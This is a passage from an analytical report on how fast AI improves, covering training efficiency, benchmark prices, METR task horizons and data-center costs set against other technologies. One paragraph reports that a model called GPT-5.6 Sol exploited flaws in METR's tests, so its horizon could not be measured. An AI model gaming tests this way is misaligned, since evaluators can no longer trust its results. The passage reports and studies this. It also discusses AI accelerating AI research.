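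That range could be too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more computation. If budgets stopped growing, they might search harder for methods that improve small runs. The range could also be too high, because researchers need computation to discover improvements as well as to use them. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas can look poor at small scale and then succeed at large scale, so a laboratory that runs only small experiments could miss an invention like the Transformer.

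Forethought adds that the list of scale-dependent inventions may be incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts at a constant factor of 2, but it was 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one later scaling study and 20-fold at 10^20 in another. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with computation.

Algorithmic progress also depends on researchers. Tadepalli pools several estimates of algorithmic efficiency into a rate, k, of 0.92 and puts the growth of research staff at leading laboratories at 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research effort goes with slightly more than a doubling of efficiency. As with Sahal's identity for production, the ratio does not show how much of the progress the effort causes, so if the growth of effort halved, k could eventually fall to 0.46 or stay at 0.92.

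The rate of improvement in training efficiency therefore depends on growth in budgets and research staff. A forecaster can add this rate to the rate for chips for a period when budgets and staff grow as they have recently. For a period when they grow more slowly, the forecaster should lower the efficiency rate too.

### Against the fastest measured technologies

The estimates cover almost the whole range of rates in the technology databases and go well beyond it.

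| Estimate or technology | What it covers | k (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess | All training, 2026 | 2.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 1.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2023–2024 | 1.2 |
| Ho and others (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 1.04 |
| *DNA sequencing* | Santa Fe data | 0.84 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Largest budgets, 2012–2023 | 0.74 |
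| *Optical telecommunication* | Magee's data | 0.65 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 0.52 |
| *Transistors* | Santa Fe data | 0.50 |
| Patel and Han | Small budgets, 2019–2025 | 0.45 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small budgets, ten years | 0.30 |
| *Solar modules* | Santa Fe data | 0.10 |

Four of the estimates exceed every rate in the two databases. The closest precedent is laser light intensity, which improved at a k of about 1.4 before its 19-year pause. The estimates for small budgets are typical of information technology. The estimate for inventions that help equally at every scale, k = 0.09, matches the median for Magee's energy technologies.

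Even if 1.0 is the right rate for large models, it supports only short projections. Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to improvement rate gives a volatility of 0.78 at k = 1.0, although none of the series used to fit it improved that fast. With that volatility and ten years of data, their formula predicts a median gain of 148 times over the next five years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 9 to 2,400 times.

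The databases contain no direct counterpart to scale dependence. Each series records one value per year, usually an industry price or the best performance achieved, so the data cannot be used to tell whether an invention helped large users more than small ones. Economies of scale are related, but they usually benefit small customers too. A household that buys ten solar modules benefits from the large factory that made them, but a laboratory that trains a small model gets little of the efficiency gain that a Transformer gives at the largest scale.

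Similar effects probably exist in other technologies without appearing in the data. Direct-current power lines lose less power than alternating-current lines but need expensive converter stations at both ends, so they are better only over long distances. Such a line would count as a large improvement under Magee's metric of power times distance, even though a town a few miles from its power plant would gain nothing.

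## What AI systems can do, and what it costs

Customers pay for what an AI system does, so cheaper chips and more efficient training help them only if the price of a finished result falls. The price of a fixed level of performance measures this directly. The task horizon and similar measures show what the best systems can do, regardless of price. Both kinds of measure are improving faster than almost anything in the databases.

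### The price of a given test score

AI companies usually charge by the token, but a task can become more expensive even as the token price falls. Suppose a model uses one million tokens to answer a test, at $10 per million. Its successor costs $5 per million but reasons at greater length and uses three million tokens, so the test now costs $15 instead of $10.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the price of running whole tests. For each model, they took the cheapest provider's token prices between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens the model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (faults to fix in real software).

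To compare prices at equal performance, they fitted an equation of the form

ln(price) = a + b ln[Y/(1 − Y)] − kt,

where Y is a model's score as a fraction, t is the date, and a and b are constants. The ratio Y/(1 − Y) is the odds of a correct answer. Since the odds can grow without limit while the score cannot pass 100%, their logarithm is a better partner for price than the score itself. The constant k is the rate at which the price of any given score falls.

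The main estimates cover only best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. Magee's group similarly fitted only record-breaking products. In the table below, open models are ones that anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | Best-value models included | Yearly fall in price | k (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | All | 5.3-fold | 1.67 (0.90 to 2.45) |
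| GPQA-Diamond | Open only | 4.6-fold | 1.53 (0.79 to 2.27) |
| Mock AIME | All | 11.7-fold | 2.46 (1.66 to 3.25) |
| Mock AIME | Open only | 4.7-fold | 1.54 (0.66 to 2.42) |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7-fold | 1.54 (−0.39 to 3.47) |

The researchers summarize these results as a five- to tenfold fall each year, or k = 1.6 to 2.3. Even the lower rate is almost twice that of DNA sequencing, the fastest series in the Santa Fe data. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

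The rate also depends heavily on the score. When the researchers grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond results, the price at the highest level fell 31-fold a year (k = 3.4), while the price at the lowest fell only 1.7-fold (k = 0.53, close to the transistor's 0.50). Low scores have been available for longer, so prices may fall fastest soon after a new level of ability appears and then slow down. A high rate is therefore more suitable for estimating when this year's best model will be affordable, but a company that already uses a simple model probably won't see its bill fall tenfold every year.

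### Hardware, profit margins and better methods

The price of using AI models can fall because computing gets cheaper, because models need less of it, or because sellers accept smaller profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues compared open models with closed ones. Any company can rent out an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices fell faster for closed models, which they attribute to shrinking margins. They then subtract a rate for hardware improvement from the rate for open models and credit the remainder to algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and distillation.

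Applied to the estimates in the table, this method divides k as follows.

| Cause | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| More efficient models and software | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Shrinking margins | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Total | 1.67 | 2.46 |

More efficient models account for about a threefold fall in cost each year on both tests. The hardware figure assumes that computing costs drop by 30% a year, but the title of its source, an Epoch AI analysis, refers to performance per dollar improving by 30%. That would be k = 0.26 and would raise the efficiency rate slightly, to about k = 1.26.

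The margin estimate is less reliable. On the mathematics test, a rate of 0.91 over 19 months amounts to a fourfold price cut from competition alone. That could be right, but closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics for technical reasons, and the estimate would then include those technical gains. The distinction matters for a forecast because, as with solar modules, shrinking margins can lower prices only so far.

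The threefold figure for efficiency also depends on excluding poor-value models. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. The researchers suggest that developers of the excluded models were aiming for speed or abilities the test does not measure.

### A record of 19 months

The series is far too short for the Santa Fe database or for Farmer and Lafond's error formula. The intervals above measure only how well a line fits the 19 months and don't show how likely the line is to continue. They may also be too narrow, because models whose prices changed are counted more than once. For GPQA-Diamond, for example, the 138 prices come from 93 models.

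The researchers dropped cases in which an old model's price rose because its cheapest provider had stopped offering it, which makes the measured price decline faster. Their choice of equation, which predicts price from score and date, makes it slower. When they instead predicted score from price and date, the coefficients implied much faster price falls of about 16-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 29-fold on the mathematics test. Each equation attributes all of the scatter to the variable it predicts, so the best estimate probably lies between the two results.

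Earlier estimates vary even more. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Ben Cottier and others, which estimated that token prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their own lower figures to the growing number of tokens per answer, a larger sample of models, and a later start date that excludes the market's first year or so. Another study they cite estimated that the cost of a correct answer fell 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and threefold on another.

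Systems with the same score may not be equally good, either. A distilled model can match an older system on science questions and still be worse at most other work. The price of reaching a given score then falls faster than the price of an equally useful system, a problem that solar prices per watt don't have.

The data end before chip rents rose in 2026. If hardware had contributed nothing to the decline for a year, the GPQA-Diamond rate would have dropped from 1.67 to 1.31, which is still a 3.7-fold fall in price over the year. A chip shortage can therefore slow the decline in AI prices but not stop it, unless rents rise severalfold.

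### Record performance gets more expensive

Although matching an old score keeps getting cheaper, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on all three benchmarks (k = 1.1 to 2.9). Gundlach and colleagues explain that this can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If running a model gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much computation, the record costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

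Part of the progress in scores therefore comes from paying more for each answer. If a best-value model gets 50% on GPQA-Diamond, a successor a year later would score about 79% at the average pace of such models, but only 66% at a constant price. Higher spending explains much less of the progress in mathematics and programming, possibly because developers have concentrated on reinforcement learning there. This method rewards a model for correct answers during training and need not make each answer more expensive.

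### The task horizon

Because most benchmarks soon become too easy, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. A likely reason is that AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one.

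METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a large set of tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

P = 1/[1 + (T/h)^β].

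Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, and β sets how steeply that chance drops as tasks get longer. The agent's task horizon, h, is the value of T at which the chance is 50%. The horizon for 80% success is always shorter. With β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon can have different odds on different two-hour tasks, rather than an even chance on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

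The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) cites a doubling time of seven months, or k = 1.2. METR's unrounded figure is 196 days, which gives k = 1.3. Later measurements show shorter doubling times. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | k | Doubling time, new tasks | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 1.3 | 196 days | 1.3 |
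| From 2023 | 165 days | 1.5 | 131 days | 1.9 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 2.3 | 89 days | 2.9 |

The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR believes the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the choice of tasks can alter k by a quarter or more. Estimates for the price of solar modules have no comparable weakness, because a watt is the same unit every year.

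Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks, in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (k = 2.3, or tenfold growth each year).

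Forecasts based on the longer record turned out too low. In January 2026, the best task horizon was about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or a working week. Farmer and Lafond had found that a technology's whole record usually gives better forecasts than its last few years, but for the task horizon the last few years have given better forecasts so far.

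### How well anyone can measure long horizons

The latest horizons are much less certain than the early ones. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of these under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. By February the best models were solving most of the set. Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR began to warn that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

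Cheating also complicated METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how the evaluators treated attempts in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. R&D World reported that the horizon was about 11 hours if the evaluators counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if they discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

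An error in the length of the horizon does not necessarily change its growth rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and k would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR hired more skilled people for harder tasks, their fast times would make the longest tasks look too short and the measured growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

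### Why test scores have no yearly rate

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that scores 47% can double its score only once. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of the year. With only six points left, the benchmark will show little further progress however much the models improve.

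Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. If a model's log-odds rise by one each year, starting from a score of 50%, its score goes to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The yearly gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 15 to 7, even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate.

Epoch AI's index combines many such curves. Ho and colleagues assume that a model with capability C gets a score of

1/[1 + exp(−α(C − D))]

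on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Models that have taken some of the same tests link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so GPT-2 and GPT-5 can have places on one scale even though no single test could usefully compare them.

On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This rate can't be converted to a percentage because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 27% higher, but if the zero point were ten units lower, the same gap would be an increase of only 5%.

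The index tracks the task horizon closely. For models with both measurements, Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85. By this formula, an index gain of 0.55 a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year (k = 2.0), so the horizon doubles about every four months. The two measures support each other, although both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

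Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal intervals. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heating, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same improvement as going from 20 hours to 40. The objection applies less to prices, since a dollar saved is worth about the same at any point on the curve. The objection means that k = 2.3 describes task length accurately but may be a poor measure of how quickly AI becomes more useful.

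### How much of the trend is spending

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year (k = 1.6). Computing power per dollar improves at about a quarter of that rate (k = 0.40). Most of the remaining 1.2 comes from larger budgets, including the cost of running chips for longer. If budgets account for all of it, spending on the largest training runs grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $42 billion in five years and $18 trillion in ten, more than half of what the American economy produces in a year. Budget growth will have to slow long before then.

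The equation that Ho and colleagues used to estimate training efficiency suggests how slower growth in computation might affect capability. In it, better methods raise capability by 0.297 a year, and each unit of growth in the logarithm of computation adds 0.168. Fivefold yearly growth in computation therefore adds 0.27, for a total of 0.57, close to the 0.55 they measured directly. If budgets stopped growing but chips kept getting cheaper, computation would add only 0.07 and the total would fall to 0.36. By the formula linking the index to the horizon, the horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from 4 months to about 6.

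That assumes methods keep improving at the same pace, which is unlikely if part of their benefit appears only in larger training runs. If training efficiency slowed to k = 0.5, the top of the range suggested earlier for runs that stop growing, the horizon would double about every 15 months (k = 0.56), which is about the rate for hard disks. These figures are rough because the equation leaves out the computation that models use after training, but they show how much of a rate above 2 may depend on budgets.

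Developers may also have raised the recent rate by shifting more of their spending on computation to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of that spending, because a company can raise the share from 1% to 50% only once. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

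Aviation has a similar series of speed records. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, and in 1967 the X-15, an American rocket plane, reached 4,520. The record grew at k = 0.08 over those 64 years. No crewed, powered aircraft has flown faster since, because no government has wanted to pay for one. The record was a poor guide to the speed of passenger travel, which is still about an eighth of the X-15's.

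Each year's best AI performance later becomes cheap, whereas flying at the X-15's 4,520 miles per hour never did. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, if a new record costs ten times as much to run as the previous one, the price of matching it falls to the old level in about 11 to 17 months. Spending helps raise the record, and falling prices then make that level of ability affordable. If budgets stopped growing, new records would come more slowly, but existing abilities could keep getting cheaper for some time.

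### Tasks that a computer can check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, so developers can train a model on millions of automatically graded attempts. They can't grade the choice of a research question this way, because its success may take years to judge.

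Several results from 2026 support them. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, which focus heavily on programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on a fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems, but it had only one year of earlier data, too little to rule acceleration out. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

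METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance is still improving, from best results "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. No one can yet calculate a k for judgment from these results because they are grades, not lengths of time.

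Ordinary work is also harder for AI than the tests suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents perform work inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% when agents checked on training runs to 25% when they wrote complex code for running models. Success evidently depends on the kind of task as well as its length.

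### A lower level or a slower rate

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on the task horizon are badly misleading. An extrapolation from Epoch AI's index gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is harsh because it sets the best model in existence against the models those companies were using. For the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41.

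The horizon on real work can grow quickly even though it is far below the horizon on tests. The gap, a factor of 133, is about seven doublings. If the horizon on real work also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 26.7 hours about two years after the horizon on tests did. If it doubles once a year, the lag will be about seven years. The disagreement is therefore about the growth rate for real work, which nobody has measured for long. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, which favors the two-year lag. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, which favors the longer lag. Four months is too short to decide, and some of the company's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam also discusses.

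Even if AI were improving quickly at real work, we could not tell from that alone how soon it would change the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organizations will determine how fast that happens. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and convince its regulators, and the cost of these steps does not fall fivefold each year.

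The opposing view is that AI companies can avoid most such delays by using AI to improve AI, because they write their own rules and their staff already work with agents every day. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is already happening and that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

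Cotra relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup, with wide uncertainty, to AI's own contribution to research and identifies no bottleneck that would stop a further increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speedup came from larger budgets.

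The history of computing already includes some of this feedback, since engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades. Computing power per dollar still improves at an ordinary rate for the industry. In that work, people chose what to try next. Cotra's forecast depends on AI taking over more of that choice, which is the kind of open-ended task that models still do poorly in METR's tests.

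## Electricity, buildings and equipment

Chips and software improve quickly, but an AI data center also needs a building, transformers, cooling and a constant supply of electricity. These inputs get cheaper slowly, if at all. If they made up most of the cost of AI, that cost would fall at their pace instead of the chips'. How soon that could happen depends mainly on their share of the cost today and on how much computation each watt supports.

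### Where the money goes

Epoch AI models a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's GB200 servers. The data center costs about $8.5 billion a year when the purchase price is spread over the life of the equipment. *The finances of AI* puts the purchase price at $38 billion, operating costs at $0.9 billion a year, and servers at 60% of the total yearly cost. The other shares in the table follow approximately from these totals and the model's yearly capital charges, which are 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for facilities.

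| Input | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Servers | 60% |
| Networking | about 8% |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | about 21% |
| Electricity | about 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other operating costs | about 4% |

Electricity comes to $0.59 billion a year, assuming that the computing equipment runs at 71% of capacity, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. The brokerage Bernstein's estimate is $1.3 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a full gigawatt of consumption around the clock. At $1.3 billion, electricity would make up about 14% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model.

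Estimates of the purchase price also differ. Bernstein puts it at $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% going to GPUs, 13% to networking and almost a third to mechanical and electrical systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion, including $30 billion (68%) for computing hardware. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that hardware makes up about 80%. Slow inputs therefore account for between a fifth and a third of the purchase price.

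These shares also depend on how long owners keep their chips. Epoch AI's yearly total rises to about $13 billion if owners replace computing equipment after three years, and falls to $7 billion if they keep it for seven. Electricity's share is less than 5% in the first case and more than 8% in the second. If chips improved more slowly, owners would have less reason to replace them, and the inputs that improve slowly would make up a larger share of the total.

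A training run uses the same kind of data center for a few months, so its computing bill divides in roughly the same way, but developers also pay their researchers. In 2024 Ben Cottier and others estimated that energy made up 2% to 6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and that chips and staff were the largest costs. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computation for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

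### Recent prices

Farmer and Trancik found that retail electricity in the United States cost about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for forty years, with no clear trend, while solar electricity became more than a hundred times cheaper. The average customer paid 8.1 cents in 2005, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2025), and about 13 cents in 2024. That rise of about 60% roughly matches general inflation, so k was close to zero over that period.

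Changes in electricity prices differ widely between states. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* describes sharp increases in California, Maine and Maryland between 2019 and 2025, but declines after inflation in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. It attributes the changes to grid repairs, extreme weather, natural gas prices and rising demand. Electricity prices are therefore a poor measure of how fast power plants improve. A company that can choose where to build also does not have to pay the national average price.

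The consultancy Turner & Townsend found that the cost per watt of building a conventional, air-cooled data center rose 5.5% in its 2025 index, according to Quartz (2026). That corresponds to k = −0.05 before adjusting for inflation. Quartz adds that facilities designed for AI can cost $20 million per megawatt or more, compared with $10 million to $12 million for conventional ones. Much of that difference comes from denser equipment and liquid cooling, so it reflects a change of product rather than a price trend. The difference may also be smaller, because Epoch AI's model uses a premium of only 7% to 10% for liquid cooling, also from Turner & Townsend.

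Electrical equipment is in short supply. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers in North America waited one year on average for a large transformer, and they now wait more than two, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A shortage like this tends to push prices up, as happened with chip rents in 2026.

Even a steep rise in power equipment prices would add little to the cost of AI. Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of the purchase price of a data center and transformers about 5%. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* (2025) puts all power equipment at 35% to 40% of spending on everything except computing hardware, which would be about 12% of Epoch AI's $44 billion. If all this equipment became 70% more expensive, the purchase price would rise by about 8%. At k = 0.40, progress in computing would offset that in less than three months.

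Phillips-Robins and colleagues find similarly small effects in a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data center. Doubling the price of electricity would lower the data center's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by $441 million, or about 4%. Doubling the price of gas turbines would lower it by $168 million if the operator generated its own power while waiting for a grid connection.

### Computation per watt

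Builders charge by the watt and utilities by the kilowatt-hour, so more efficient chips reduce the cost of buildings and electricity per computation. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, or k = 0.34, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a building with a fixed power supply could support 30 times as much computation after ten years. The building's cost per computation would fall by 97%, even if construction methods never improved.

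Gains in computation per watt therefore make the cost of electricity per computation fall quickly, even though electricity itself is a slow-improving input. This cost falls at k = 0.34 if the price of electricity stays flat, and at about 0.29 if the price rises by 5.5% a year. Solar modules, the best-known success among energy technologies, have improved at only 0.10 since 1980.

Better chips do not automatically make the rest of a data center more efficient. GPUs use only about 40% of its power, and the remainder goes to other processors, networking, cooling and losses. Cooling needs fall as chips give off less heat, but networking equipment has to be improved separately. There is also little left to gain from reducing overheads such as cooling. In Epoch AI's model, they add 14% to the electricity that the computing equipment uses, so eliminating them would produce a one-time cut of 12%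 in total consumption.

Although each computation needs less energy, total consumption is rising fast. AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, so power demand grows about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Five more years of 2.4-fold growth would bring that to more than 2,000 gigawatts, over half of the world's average electricity output today. Growth has to slow before then, and under Wright's law, slower growth in production would also slow the improvement of chips.

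### A cost with a fast part and a slow part

Suppose that 80% of the cost of a computation falls at k = 0.40 and the other 20% stays flat. After t years, the total as a fraction of its starting value is

0.8 exp(−0.40t) + 0.2.

If 20% of a cost stays flat and the other 80% falls at k = 0.40 per year, the total falls to 31% of its starting level after five years and 21% after ten, and it cannot fall below 20%. If the whole cost fell at that rate, it would reach 14% after five years and 2% after ten. The flat part grows from 20% of the total to 65% after five years and 93% after ten.

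At any moment, the k of the total is the average of the two parts' rates, weighted by their current shares. It starts at 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 and falls to 0.14 after five years and 0.03 after ten. A forecaster who measured only the first year or two would find a rate typical of computer hardware and greatly overestimate the improvement over the following decade.

For AI, the slow inputs start at about 32% of the yearly cost. That share would make the floor even higher if their cost per computation stayed flat, which happens only if computation per watt stops improving. The table compares that case with three others. In all four, the cost of servers and networking per computation falls at k = 0.40.

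| Assumption about the slow inputs | Total cost after 5 years | After 10 years | Slow share after 10 years | Average k over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat per computation | 41% | 33% | 96% | 0.11 |
| Computation per watt improves at k = 0.17, prices flat | 23% | 7% | 82% | 0.26 |
| Computation per watt improves at k = 0.34, prices rise 5.5% a year | 17% | 3% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Computation per watt improves at k = 0.34, prices flat | 15% | 2% | 46% | 0.38 |

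As long as chips keep getting more efficient at the recent rate, the slow inputs barely affect the overall trend, even if their prices rise 5.5% a year faster than inflation. Halving the rate of efficiency improvement affects the trend more than those price rises do. The second row is probably still too optimistic, because the advances that make chips more efficient also help make computation cheaper. If efficiency improved more slowly, the price of computation would probably fall more slowly too.

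So far, the slow inputs do not seem to be taking a larger share of the purchase price. Bank of America expects computing equipment's share to rise from 80% to 84% with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a Rubin data center to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt and to hold up to 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks would make up 69% of the price, almost the same as the hardware share in Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate.

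One reason is that Nvidia can charge more per watt when its chips do more work per watt. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of the purchase price. It calculates that a data center built around other companies' specialized chips, which carry lower margins, would cost about 19% less. If the mechanical and electrical systems cost the same, their share of the total cost would rise from about a third to about two-fifths. Competition among chip makers could therefore increase the share of the slowly improving inputs without any change in technology.

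### Smil's case against Moore's law as a guide

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, argued in the 2015 IEEE Spectrum column *Moore's Curse* that electronics had given people unrealistic expectations of other technologies. Smil put Moore's law at 46% a year, but wrote that the food, energy, materials and transport that modern life depends on mostly improve by 1.5% to 3% a year.

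According to Smil, American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbine generators rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century. The fuel economy of new American cars improved by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014. Intercontinental travel sped up by 5.6% a year between the ocean liners of 1900 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, but has hardly sped up since.

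These examples make slow progress look more universal than it is. Several are efficiencies, which physics limits, and most describe systems that were already mature. Smil also counts LEDs and solar cells among the products that benefited from microchips, and so leaves two of the faster-improving technologies out of the comparison. The median k is about 0.06 in the full Santa Fe collection and 0.09 for the energy technologies that Magee's group measured. Both are at least twice the top of Smil's usual range. Smil's rates are a better guide to steel or steam turbines than to a new energy technology.

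Nagy and colleagues replied to Bill Gates that information technology improves exponentially, as other technologies do, but at a different rate. Smil's figures are compatible with this. A technology that improves by 2% a year takes 35 years to double. The shared exponential pattern gives forecasters no reason to expect steel to start improving faster.

For AI, the dispute is therefore about how much of the cost comes from the slowly improving technologies Smil describes. They account for about a third of a data center's yearly cost, and even that part falls per computation as chips do more computation per watt. Smil's rates would be a good guide to the cost of computation only if chips stopped getting more efficient.

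### Better algorithms as a substitute

Better algorithms can also make up for expensive power. A model that needs half as many operations to produce an answer needs roughly half the chips, half the building and half the electricity. If the number of operations per answer falls at a rate a, the cost of an answer in the 80/20 example becomes

exp(−at) × [0.8 exp(−0.40t) + 0.2].

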